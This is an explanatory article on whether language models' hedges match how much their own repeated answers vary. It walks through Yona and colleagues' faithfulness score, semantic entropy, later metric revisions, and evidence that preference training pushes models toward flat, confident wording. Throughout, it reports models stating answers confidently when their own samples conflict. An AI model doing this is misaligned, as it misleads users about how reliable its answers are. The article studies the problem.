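# Do a Language Model's Hedges Match How Much Its Own Answers Vary?

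## Hedges, repeated answers and what it means for them to match

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, write a new answer each time someone asks them a question, so their answers to the same question can conflict. People who are unsure of what they are saying tend to show it with expressions like "probably" or "I think", which linguists call hedges. Since about 2020, researchers have been testing whether a model's hedges also show when it is unsure, and more recently whether it hedges on questions where its own answers conflict.

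Suppose someone asks a model "Who wrote the screenplay for *The Dress*?" 20 times, each time in a fresh conversation. Twelve answers name Alex van Warmerdam and eight name Harold Pinter. None of them includes a hedge such as "maybe". The counts are made up, but the two names are real outputs. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) reports Pinter from an ordinary prompt and van Warmerdam from a prompt that asked for hedging. Someone who asks only once, as most people do, gets one confident name and no sign that the model also gives another.

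### How one model comes to give two answers

A model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to give "footballer" a high probability because Messi appears so often in its training text. After "John Smith is a", the probabilities are spread almost evenly across professions, so the model may well write something false.

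A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. At temperature 1, the software uses those probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, it squares them and rescales them to add up to one, which gives 0.69 and 0.31. At 2, it takes their square roots and rescales those, which gives 0.55 and 0.45. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one. Picking the most likely token at every step is called greedy decoding, and 20 greedy runs would give essentially the same name 20 times. So a 12-to-8 split describes a model at a particular temperature, and the split would have been different at another.

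The main reason to treat variation in a model's answers as a sign of uncertainty is that it predicts mistakes. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, drew ten answers per question from OPT, an openly available model, and counted how many different meanings they contained. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the count averaged 1.89 when the model had the question right and 3.89 when it had it wrong. The gap was much smaller, 1.27 against 1.77, on questions that came with a passage to read. They also found that raising the temperature makes the answers more varied but less accurate, and that the variation predicted errors best at an intermediate temperature of 0.5.

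Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering "Paris", 40% of "It's Paris" and 10% of "London". Comparing only the wording gives three different answers, even though the first two mean the same thing and together have a 90% chance. Kuhn and colleagues used a smaller language model to merge any two answers that imply each other. They then summarized the remaining spread as a single number, semantic entropy, which is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as their meanings vary more.

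*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested the measure on 30 combinations of model and task. Given one wrong answer and one right one, the measure rated the wrong one as more uncertain about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for a version that ignored meaning and 50% for chance. It catches arbitrary errors, which change from run to run. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might name the right variant of a protein on one run and a wrong variant on the next. The measure misses common misconceptions that a model has absorbed, because the model repeats them on every run and its answers don't vary.

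### Putting a number on the wording and on the answers

Comparing hedges with samples requires a number for each. Decisiveness is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a reader would give an assertion judging by its wording alone. Intrinsic confidence is the share of the model's resampled answers that do not contradict the assertion. In the screenplay example, "van Warmerdam" has an intrinsic confidence of 0.6 and "Pinter" 0.4. Yona and colleagues deliberately chose to test for contradiction, which is looser than requiring answers to have the same meaning. If a model is asked where Barack Obama was born and answers "Hawaii" on some runs and "Honolulu, Hawaii" on others, its answers differ in meaning but do not contradict each other.

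The word "intrinsic" is a little too strong, because the figure is estimated from a small number of sampled answers, not measured inside the model. With 20 samples and a true agreement rate of 0.6, we would expect 12 answers to agree, but chance alone would often give 10 or 14.

A flat sentence scores close to 1 for decisiveness even though it makes no claim to be certain, and there is evidence that readers take it that way. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people in the United States hard questions about capital cities, along with the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. They relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on strengtheners such as "I'm certain it's". When the reply opened with a hedge, about 90% chose to look the answer up.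 So the flat answer about *The Dress* sounds close to certain but rests on a 12-to-8 split, and Yona and colleagues turned this gap into a score.

### Samples, facts and stated numbers

Researchers call it faithful calibration when a model's wording agrees with its own samples. With the samples split 12 to 8, "I think it was Alex van Warmerdam" would be about right, and it would still be faithful even if Pinter wrote the film.

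Factual calibration is agreement between confidence and how often the answers are correct. A single answer is either right or wrong, so checking calibration takes many answers. For example, a tester can collect every answer that opens with "I'm fairly sure" and count how many are correct.

A model asked for its confidence can also state a number, such as "90%", and a hedge could agree with that number. But the number is also generated text. "Almost certainly" agrees with "90%", yet both would misdescribe repeated answers that split 12 to 8.

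If a misconception leads a model to give the same false answer all 20 times, faithful calibration requires it to state that answer without hedging, while factual calibration requires a hedge. Researchers disagree about which kind of calibration a model should aim for.

Answers can also vary because the question is ambiguous. Yona and colleagues give the example of someone asking when *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* came out. Some answers might give the film's date and others the book's, and all of them would be correct. "I'm not sure" would be a poor response. It would be more useful to specify the interpretation, as in "If you mean the film's global premiere, 4 November 2001." Counting contradictions doesn't distinguish ambiguity from missing knowledge, so Yona and colleagues tried to keep ambiguous questions out of their test.

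The technical names for the two kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse because papers use them differently. Kuhn and colleagues follow the usual convention, in which "epistemic" uncertainty comes from missing information and "aleatoric" uncertainty comes from the data itself, such as an unclear question. Yona and colleagues swap the labels. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) classes semantic entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, although much of what it picks up in a trivia quiz seems to come from the model not knowing the answer.

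### From chatbot manners to repeated sampling

Early work tried to match a model's hedges to whether its answers were correct. *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (Mielke, Szlam and colleagues, 2020) studied BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot that answered under 5% of trivia questions correctly. It answered 29% of the questions in a confident tone, and only about 14% of those confident answers were right. The team trained a second program to predict whether an answer would be correct, then had the chatbot reword its answer to sound as confident as the prediction warranted. Afterwards, 38.9% of the confident answers were right.

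In the final test of 3,793 questions, the number of confident answers fell from 1,062 to 72, and the number that were both confident and right fell from roughly 145 to 28. That large loss may be acceptable for a chatbot that knew so little. A predictor that saw only the question did almost as well as one that also saw the answer, so the new hedges could have come largely from which kinds of question BlenderBot tended to fail, whether or not its answers varied.

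In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to follow each answer to an arithmetic problem with its confidence, stated as a percentage or a word. They labelled each training answer with GPT-3's average accuracy on that type of problem, so a correct "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low label merely because GPT-3 was bad at two-digit multiplication. On unfamiliar problems with several right answers ("Name any prime number below 208"), the stated percentages had a squared error of 22.0, compared with 37.4 for the probabilities GPT-3 gave its own answers (lower is better). On multiplication and division, the stated percentages had the higher error, 15.5 compared with 10.4.

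In that paper, words with a meaning, such as "lowest", worked slightly less well as confidence labels than meaningless names did, a small result that bears directly on hedges. The method did not depend on what the words mean to a reader. Lin and colleagues also pointed out that a model could become well calibrated by imitating a well-calibrated person, without reporting anything about its own state.

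Work on sampling in 2023 did not consider wording. Kuhn and colleagues measured how much short answers varied, and Manakul and colleagues did something similar for whole passages. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style articles, drew 20 more versions of each, and checked every sentence of the original against the new versions. Annotators found 73% of the 1,908 original sentences at least partly inaccurate, and sentences that the new versions did not support were more likely to be inaccurate. The method needs only the model's output text, so it works on commercial models whose internals are closed. A year later, Yona and colleagues combined research on wording and sampling by comparing a model's wording with its own samples.

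### Why the answers come out flat

Zhou and colleagues tested nine models from 2023 in the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families on 284 multiple-choice questions with 49 different prompts. Under an ordinary prompt, the share of answers with any hedge or strengthener was 5% according to the paper's text and 0% according to its table. Prompts that asked for such expressions raised the share to about 65%, and the models then used strengtheners more often than hedges. Of the answers that expressed certainty, 53% were correct, compared with 32% of the hedged answers and 25% for blind guessing. The wording therefore carried some information about correctness, but 53% is far too low to justify saying "I'm certain". Zhou and colleagues compared the wording only with correctness and did not check whether the hedged answers were also the unstable ones.

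They trace the reluctance to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a late stage of training in which people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and the language model is trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In both the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families, versions from before this stage used more hedges than strengtheners, and versions from after it used more strengtheners than hedges. A public reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

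The human choices show the same tendency, but only weakly. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers that people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%), so the raters liked hedges less without preferring emphatic language. A difference of about half a percentage point is a weak explanation for so large a shift in the models. Raters may also have rejected some hedged answers because they were worse answers, rather than because they hedged. The study did not retrain a model on corrected preferences to see whether the hedges came back.

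Later work supports the part about reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that every reward model in its tests significantly preferred direct wrong answers, and that their accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average when the correct answer came with an expression of uncertainty. That comparison changes only the opening words of the answer, which removes the worry about quality, at least for the reward models. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, cites another study that found a bias towards high-certainty answers both in a reward model and in a language model trained directly on human preferences, without a reward model. It is still unclear how much of the models' flat wording comes from the raters.

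Even before that stage, a model's hedges may have little to do with doubt. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) counted expressions of doubt and certainty in posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose text is common in training data. "It could be" and "Maybe it's" were about twice as frequent in answers as in questions, while "I'm sure" and "It must be" were less than half as frequent. The "I think" in an answer was often just polite, as in "I think this should work for you". A model that learned to hedge from such posts learned polite hedges as well as doubtful ones. Correcting the raters' bias might well bring back more hedges, but not necessarily on the questions where the answers split 12 to 8.

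## The first test: confident wording over inconsistent answers

Yona and colleagues asked five commercial models about 1,900 short factual questions and compared the wording of each answer with 20 more answers to the same question. None of the models hedged when given an ordinary prompt, even where their own answers conflicted. Some hedged when the prompt asked them to, but their hedges only loosely matched how much their answers varied. Later studies have also used the paper's score, so the details of how it works matter for much of the research since.

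### Scoring a single answer

A response can contain several assertions, each with its own wording. For example, a model might state flatly that Barack Obama is an American politician and then add, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." The score treats these as two assertions. Each has a decisiveness *d* and an intrinsic confidence *c*, both between 0 and 1, and the faithfulness score is one minus the average gap between them:

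faithfulness score = 1 − (|d₁ − c₁| + |d₂ − c₂| + … + |dₙ − cₙ|) ÷ n

Suppose the first assertion has a decisiveness of 1.0 and no sample contradicts it, so its confidence is also 1.0. The birth year has a decisiveness of 0.5, but only 2 of the 20 samples contradict it, so its confidence is 0.9. The gaps are 0 and 0.4, which average 0.2, so the response scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The answers in the experiments typically made a single assertion, for which the formula reduces to 1 − |d − c|.

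Yona and colleagues scored decisiveness as a number because a yes-or-no label would group "I'm almost sure" with "I have no idea". A judge model, Google's Gemini Ultra, assigned the scores. Its instructions included scored example answers about which episode of the television series *Criminal Minds* has a character become a profiler. An answer that began with "I think" got 0.8. An answer of "either the first or second episode" counted as two assertions, each scored 0.5.

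To check the judge, they added phrases such as "Highly likely" to 100 answers and compared its scores with the probabilities that people in a survey attached to those phrases. The scores generally agreed with the survey, but *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) later reported a correlation of only 0.21 using the same scoring setup on 300 answers.

To measure intrinsic confidence, the judge model decided whether each of the 20 extra answers contradicted the answer being scored. Confidence is one minus the share that did. (The paper's text omits the "one minus", but its equation includes it.) The judge was more reliable at this task. On 100 examples, its confidence scores correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' labels.

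Counting contradictions can give a very different confidence score from grouping answers by meaning, as Kuhn and colleagues did. If a model asked for Obama's birthplace answered "Hawaii" half the time and "Honolulu, Hawaii" the other half, grouping by meaning would give a confidence of 0.5, and the model would seem to need a hedge. Counting contradictions would give 1.0, because the two answers are compatible. According to Yona and colleagues, this matters in practice because models often add detail that the question did not require.

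The looser test has a drawback, because the judge is also instructed to treat a refusal as contradicting nothing. Suppose 12 of 20 samples name Alex van Warmerdam as the screenwriter of *The Dress* and the other eight decline to answer. His name would get a confidence of 1.0, which seems too high when the model declined 40% of the time. This probably mattered little with the ordinary prompt, since the models declined to answer only about 1% of the questions.

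When the other eight samples name Harold Pinter, as in the earlier example, the confidence in van Warmerdam is 0.6. The table shows how different wordings would score in that case, along with two cases in which all 20 samples agree. The decisiveness values are made up.

| Answer | Decisiveness | Contradicting samples | Intrinsic confidence | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was Alex van Warmerdam." | 1.0 | 8 of 20 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
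| "It was probably Alex van Warmerdam." | 0.65 | 8 of 20 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| "I really don't know. Alex van Warmerdam?" | 0.2 | 8 of 20 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| "It was Alex van Warmerdam." | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| "It was probably Alex van Warmerdam." | 0.65 | 0 of 20 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

Adding "probably" raises the score from 0.60 to 0.95 when the samples are split and lowers it from 1.00 to 0.65 when they agree. The score therefore penalizes unnecessary hedges as well as missing ones. It doesn't show whether an answer hedged too much or too little, since the flat answer and the very doubtful one both get 0.60 on the split question. None of the scores depends on who actually wrote the film.

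### Averaging over many questions

The simplest way to score a whole model is to average its faithfulness scores over all the questions, which the paper calls mean faithful generation, or MFG. The problem with MFG is that an answer with no hedges always gets a score equal to its intrinsic confidence, so a model that never hedges gets an MFG equal to its average confidence.

Two models that never hedge can get very different MFG scores. If the first has a confidence of 1.0 on 90 of 100 questions and 0.2 on the other ten, its MFG is 0.92. If the second has a confidence of 1.0 on 50 and 0.2 on the other 50, its MFG is 0.60. Neither model adjusts its wording to its samples. The first scores higher only because its answers conflict on fewer questions. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also points out that a mostly confident model can get a high MFG by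 sounding sure every time, even though that wording is wrong for the questions on which its confidence is low.

Yona and colleagues therefore used conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. They sorted the answers by intrinsic confidence into ten bins, averaged the faithfulness scores within each bin, and then averaged those bin scores, so a bin with ten answers counts as much as a bin with 90. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes the bins as equal in width, so the first would hold confidences from 0 to 0.1.

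Both imaginary models would now score 0.60, the average of 0.2 and 1.0, if we skip the eight empty bins. Empty bins are one reason researchers later revised cMFG. If its answers were spread over all ten bins, a model that never hedges would average about 0.05 in the lowest bin and 0.95 in the highest, for an overall cMFG of about 0.5. The paper uses 0.5 as its baseline.

### The questions and the four prompts

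Yona and colleagues used 932 questions from each of two sets, PopQA and Natural Questions. PopQA was generated from the public database Wikidata, and they kept only its questions about directors, screenwriters, producers, authors, birthplaces and occupations. Many PopQA questions concern obscure people and works, so a model that matches its wording to its confidence should often hedge. Natural Questions consists of real questions that people typed into Google.

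To exclude ambiguous questions, the team used an existing list of unambiguous questions for Natural Questions and rules of thumb for PopQA, such as keeping only questions with a single listed answer. Some ambiguous questions still got through the rules. With one of the hedging prompts, the model's response to the question of who produced "Right Now" was that several songs and projects have that title. Asking for clarification was right, but the hedge was unrelated to missing knowledge.

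The paper swaps the usual meanings of "epistemic" and "aleatoric", which adds to the confusion. Its appendix labels model uncertainty aleatoric and says the study is about model uncertainty, but then leaves "aleatoric uncertainty" to future work. Its plainer terms, "model uncertainty" and "data uncertainty", are safer to rely on.

The five models were Gemini Nano, Pro and Ultra from Google and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo from OpenAI. Each produced the answer to be scored by greedy decoding, with four different prompts:

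- The plain prompt asked for a full answer of at most one sentence.
- The granularity prompt added an instruction to be less specific when unsure, for example by giving a decade instead of a year.
- The uncertainty prompt added an instruction to convey any uncertainty "by precisely hedging this answer".
- The last prompt combined that instruction with four worked examples, two of them hedged.

Yona and colleagues made the worked examples separately for each model. They ran the model on trivia questions and picked ten answers that none of its samples contradicted and ten that at least one sample contradicted. They then rewrote the second ten by hand so that the hedge roughly matched the model's confidence. Each prompt used four of these 20 examples, and the reported scores average three random draws. The models therefore saw faithful hedges based on their own confidence, which is about as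 much help as a short prompt can provide.

### Flat answers, then loosely placed hedges

The table gives the cMFG for each model and prompt on PopQA, where the best results occurred.

| Prompt | Gemini Nano | Gemini Pro | Gemini Ultra | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Granularity | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Uncertainty | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
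| Uncertainty with examples | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

With the plain prompt, every model scored between 0.52 and 0.57 across the two sets of questions, and none expressed any uncertainty. More accurate models generally gave more consistent answers, but even the most consistent one had an average confidence of only about 0.8 on PopQA. Because it never hedged, its MFG would also have been about 0.8, which would look respectable even though the model never adjusted its wording.

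Because no model hedged, the spread in scores from 0.52 to 0.57 can't reflect better or worse hedging. It presumably comes from how each model's confidence values happened to fall within the bins, so other differences of a few hundredths may not mean much either. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 scored 0.57 with the plain prompt, where it never hedged, and the same with both prompts that asked for hedges.

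The granularity prompt left the scores between 0.51 and 0.54, but this test could hardly have produced any other result. A model unsure of a birth year might sensibly answer "the 1960s". Fewer samples would contradict that answer, so the model's confidence would rise and the answer would move to a higher bin. But unhedged answers average about 0.5 across the bins no matter how many are in the high ones, so the improvement doesn't raise cMFG. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the models became vaguer when they were unsure.

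Only the two uncertainty prompts produced hedges, and their effect was erratic. Gemini Ultra scored 0.70 on PopQA with the instruction alone, the highest score in the study, but dropped to 0.53 when the prompt also included worked examples. GPT-4 rose from 0.58 to 0.63 with the examples, and Gemini Nano's scores barely changed. On Natural Questions, the best result for any model and prompt was 0.59. If a model could reliably report its own consistency when asked, we would expect good examples to help, or at least not to lower its scores.

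Yona and colleagues also plotted decisiveness against confidence for two of the best combinations and found only a weak correlation. The models hedged some answers that their samples supported and flatly stated others that their samples contradicted. cMFG still rose, but it can rise even when decisiveness doesn't track confidence. A model that hedged a random half of its answers at a decisiveness of 0.5 and stated the rest flatly would score about 0.63, the same as GPT-4's best result. The plots are therefore better evidence than the scores of whether the models hedged the right answers.

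The models also refused more often with the uncertainty prompts. They declined 1% of questions with the plain prompt and 3% with the granularity prompt, but 10% with the uncertainty prompt and 8% when it included examples. A refusal makes no assertion to score, so the study left refusals out. That is hard to avoid, but it means that declining a question on which its answers conflicted did not improve a model's score, even when declining was reasonable. The rows of the table therefore cover slightly different questions. If the models mostly declined the questions they were least sure of, the answers scored under the uncertainty prompts came from an easier set, although cMFG reduces this problem by giving each level of confidence the same weight.

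Yona and colleagues showed that the models they tested did not hedge faithfully by default and that simply asking them to did not reliably fix this. They conclude that their results suggest language models are "incapable" of faithfully conveying their uncertainty, which is stronger than the evidence supports. The tests covered five models from two companies, short factual answers and prompts with no more than four examples, and the researchers say that prompts with many more examples might work better.

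Yona and colleagues presented the paper in November 2024, and the models they tested are now several generations old, but newer models show broadly the same pattern. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust*, the leading models of 2026 typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that they also struggled to express different levels of confidence with different hedges.

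### What changed besides the wording

The paper prints ten randomly chosen pairs in which a model answered without hedging with the plain prompt but hedged with the worked examples. In some pairs, only the wording changed. For example, the model named Carl Bessai as the producer of the film *No Clue* with the plain prompt, and wrote "I'm not certain, but I believe Carl Bessai was the producer" with the examples.

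In other pairs the answer changed too. When asked who sang "Silver Bells" with Blake Shelton on the television show *The Voice*, the model first named Gwen Stefani. With the examples, it wrote that it was uncertain but "it might have been Xenia". Four of the ten hedged answers name a different person or radio station from the flat answer, and *The Dress* is one of them. The flat wording was clearly misleading for these four questions, because a small change to the prompt changed the answer.

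The pairs also show that a hedge is hard to judge from its wording. Two of the ten hedged answers only add "As of my last update", once before saying that Mexico last reached the World Cup quarter-finals in 1986. The phrase means that the information may be out of date, but doesn't suggest that the model would give a different year if asked again. The paper doesn't print the intrinsic confidence for any of the pairs, so a reader can't tell whether the doubt about Carl Bessai was justified.

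### Two related tests from 2024

Two other teams compared stated and internal confidence that year, though neither checked hedges against repeated answers. *Confidence Under the Hood* (Kumar, Morabito and colleagues, 2024) used multiple-choice questions and measured a model's internal confidence as the probability it gave its chosen option relative to the other options. When the answer is a single letter, resampling would give a similar estimate, since a model that gives "B" a probability of 0.7 should choose it in about 70% of samples at temperature 1.

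They then showed the model the question, the options and its answer, and asked how certain it was on a six-step scale from "very certain" to "very uncertain". The prompt attributed the answer to "a language model", in case models favour their own answers. They compared the two measures using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings of the answers are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. GPT-4's correlation averaged 0.42 over five sets of questions. Two small open models, Zephyr-7B and Phi-2, stayed between −0.14 and 0.15, and they often failed to pick a step on the scale.

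An older OpenAI model trained with human feedback, text-davinci-003, had correlations of 0.25 to 0.40, compared with 0.13 to 0.19 for its predecessor without that training. This complicates the idea that human feedback stops models from expressing doubt. The training may make models hedge less in ordinary answers but rate their certainty better when asked, although the two models may have differed in other ways. The correlations also varied with the wording of the follow-up question, ranging from 0.13 to 0.26 for text-davinci-003 on one set of science questions.

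Some mismatches in the study look like faults in the model. Asked where you would worry about finding a cavity, GPT-4 gave "teeth" a probability of only 0.69, then rated itself "very certain". In other cases, the measure itself seems to be at fault. Asked "Where did you meet your best friend since Kindergarten?", GPT-4 chose "School" with a probability of 0.99, then rated its certainty at 0.2. The low rating seems more sensible than the high probability, because "School" was the most plausible option on the list but the model had no information about where the questioner met the friend.

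In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) studied longer texts. They had GPT-4 judge whether political claims were true and explain each verdict, using claims from a collection of 12,800 statements checked by the website PolitiFact. They trained GPT-4o on human ratings to measure how assertive the explanations sounded. To measure internal certainty, they had GPT-4 rate its certainty in each verdict as a number, then rescaled the numbers using claims whose truth was known. This makes the measure closer to factual calibration than to intrinsic confidence. The Spearman correlation between certainty and assertiveness was 0.3.

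They also asked 467 people in the United States to rate four explanations each. Certainty correlated at 0.15 with people's ratings and 0.05 with the trained model's scores. These figures exaggerate the mismatch because the team had rewritten many of the explanations to sound more or less assertive while keeping the same certainty figure. Among GPT-4's unedited explanations, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.14, but there were too few examples to rule out chance.

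The certainty figure may have a more serious problem. One of the paper's appendices describes it as the predicted probability that a claim is true, and another treats scores near 50 out of 100 as the most likely to be undecided. On that scale, a score near zero means "surely false". If the correlations use the scale unadjusted, a firm and well-founded verdict of "false" would count as assertive language paired with almost no certainty, and the correlation would be low even for a model whose wording matched its certainty perfectly.

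Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge another limit, which also applies to the correlations Kumar and colleagues report. A correlation shows whether wording and certainty rise together, but not whether they are at the same level. A model that sounded 30 points too sure in every answer could still get a perfect correlation, but its faithfulness score would be 0.7.

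## What the faithfulness score can and cannot show

Yona and colleagues chose 0.5 as the baseline for cMFG because a model that never hedges scores about 0.5. Later papers give this baseline a broader meaning than the score's definition supports. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) says that a score of 0.5 corresponds to "random or constant expressed confidence independent of intrinsic confidence". But a model that worded every answer as a toss-up, however much its samples varied, would score 0.75, which is higher than any model scored in the 2024 study.

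### Scores for wording that ignores confidence

The figures in this table are calculated from the definition, not measured in a study. They assume that each answer makes one assertion and that intrinsic confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1. cMFG approximates this even spread by weighting its bins equally.

| Wording | Average gap | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer fully decisive | 0.50 | 0.50 |
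| A coin flip between full and zero decisiveness | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Decisiveness picked at random between 0 and 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Every answer at 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Every answer at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

If every answer has the same decisiveness *k*, the average gap is (*k*² + (1 − *k*)²) ÷ 2, which is smallest at *k* = 0.5. The coin flip does badly because at any confidence *c* the gap is *c* half the time and 1 − *c* the other half, which averages 0.5. Two numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, which gives the score of 0.67 (1 − 1/3).

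Wording that ignores confidence can score at most 0.75, because its score is an average of the scores for constant levels of decisiveness, and none of those exceeds 0.75. A score well above that is evidence that the hedges follow the samples, provided every confidence bin contains answers. A lower score is ambiguous, and a model whose hedges follow its confidence can even score below one whose hedges don't. Suppose a model's decisiveness rises linearly from 0.7 to 1.0 as its confidence rises from 0 to 1. It would score 0.65, less than a model that words everything at 0.7. The lower score is partly fair, since the first model sounds far too sure when its answers conflict. But a user familiar with that model could still identify its less certain answers from their wording, which would be impossible with the second model.

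Gemini Ultra's 0.70 on PopQA, the best result of the 2024 study, is about what a model would get by writing "probably" in every answer. The best prompts in *MetaFaith* reached 0.75 on questions from the same set. These scores don't prove that the models hedged indiscriminately, but they don't rule it out. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues also describe scores close to or below 0.5 as worse than a random level of decisiveness would give. If the random level is evenly spread, the scores after simple requests to hedge, which averaged between 0.50 and 0.62 across the 16 models, are also worse than random.

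A score in this range therefore needs a correlation or a reliability diagram beside it. The diagram would plot average decisiveness at each level of confidence, so hedging every answer equally would give a flat line and hedging faithfully would give a diagonal. Yona and colleagues plotted decisiveness against confidence for two combinations of model and prompt. *MetaFaith* gives a Spearman correlation between decisiveness and confidence for each of its models, and 14 of the 16 lie between −0.22 and 0.23. But these correlations compare averages for whole sets of questions, not individual answers. A model could hedge its less stable answers within every set and still get a weak correlation if some prompts made it sound less sure in all its answers.

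Pooling different sets of questions can also create a correlation. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared the confidence that five small Qwen2.5 models stated with a signal read from their internal activations. The correlation was 0.09 over the pooled questions. It rose to 0.83 after they rescaled both measures separately for each model and set of questions, and they attributed most of the rise to some sets being harder than others. The correlation reported beside cMFG should therefore be computed answer by answer within a single set.

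Ghosh and colleagues make a similar argument about factual calibration. On 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, the rescaled stated confidence had an average calibration error of 0.033, compared with 0.068 for agreement among repeated answers. Stated confidence looked better because it stayed close to the overall success rate. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, it never rose above 0.5. They compare this to a forecaster who always predicts the historical average. Agreement among the answers scored twice as high on resolution (0.064 against 0.032), which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Constant hedging inflates the cMFG score in much the same way, by staying near the middle of the scale.

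### Empty bins and impossible zeros

Equal weighting works poorly when a bin contains few answers. If a model has high confidence on most questions and only three answers fall in its lowest bin, those three determine a tenth of its score. An empty bin has no average, so researchers have to skip it or fill in a value. Liu and colleagues (2026) describe filling in 0.5 and point out that this penalizes models with a narrow range of confidence. Suppose a model's confidence always lies between 0.6 and 1.0 and its wording matches that confidence perfectly. Its four occupied bins score 1.0 and its six empty ones score 0.5, so its cMFG is 0.70.

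Some entries in the main results of *MetaFaith* can't have come from this procedure. With the plain prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-Mini both score 0.00 on HaluEval, a set of questions about whether a given answer contains a hallucination. At a confidence of 0.5, even the worst possible wording is off by only 0.5, so with answers in all ten bins the lowest possible cMFG is about 0.25. Filling empty bins with 0.5 doesn't lower that minimum.

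A few explanations seem possible:

- The calculation may have counted empty bins as zero. A model that gave the same flat, consistent verdict every time would then score 0.10, which happens to be GPT-4o-Mini's best result on HaluEval with any of the simple prompts. This alone wouldn't produce 0.00.
- It may have skipped empty bins, and the judge model may have marked every sample as contradicting the answer. That would be strange behaviour from the models, but a judge could have mishandled one-word verdicts such as "Yes".
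- The zero may stand for missing data because the judge extracted no assertions to score. The paper reports refusal rates of at most 5%, so refusals alone can't account for it.

Gemini and GPT-4o-Mini, the two models that scored zero on HaluEval, are also the only commercial models in the study. The 14 open models scored between 0.40 and 0.53 on the same task, so a processing fault looks more likely than a real difference in hedging. Leaving out HaluEval raises Gemini's plain-prompt average from 0.41 to 0.46 and GPT-4o-Mini's from 0.45 to 0.50. The problem isn't confined to HaluEval, because other scores also fall below the floor, such as OLMo2-7B's 0.08 on a set of mathematics problems.

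### The revised score

To deal with empty bins and narrow ranges, Liu and colleagues introduced cMFG* in the 2026 paper. They sort the answers by intrinsic confidence and divide them into ten groups with equal numbers of answers. Each group covers some stretch of the confidence scale, with the boundary between neighbours halfway between the highest confidence in one and the lowest in the next. The outer boundaries are the model's lowest and highest confidence. If *f* is a group's average faithfulness score and *w* is the width of its stretch, then:

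cMFG* = (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₀f₁₀) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₀)

Each of the ten groups has the same number of answers, so none can be empty. Weighting the groups by width keeps a large cluster of answers at one confidence level from dominating the score. Without the weights, the score would be the plain average over all answers. The model whose wording perfectly matches its confidence, which ranges from 0.6 to 1.0, now scores 1.0 instead of 0.70.

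A model that hedges every answer equally can still score well, especially when its confidence varies little. If confidence is spread evenly over a range of width *r*, the best constant hedge scores 1 − *r* ÷ 4, by the same arithmetic as above. That gives 0.75 over the full scale, and 0.90 for a model whose confidence ranges from 0.6 to 1.0 but who expresses 0.8 confidence in every answer.

A model that never hedges scores the midpoint of its confidence range, which is 0.50 if the range runs from 0 to 1 but 0.80 if it runs from 0.6 to 1.0. Two such models can therefore again get very different scores just because one gives more consistent answers, which is the problem cMFG was designed to solve. The score no longer has a fixed baseline of 0.5, although Liu and colleagues call it directly comparable with the old one. A reader would need to know each model's confidence range to interpret the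 new score.

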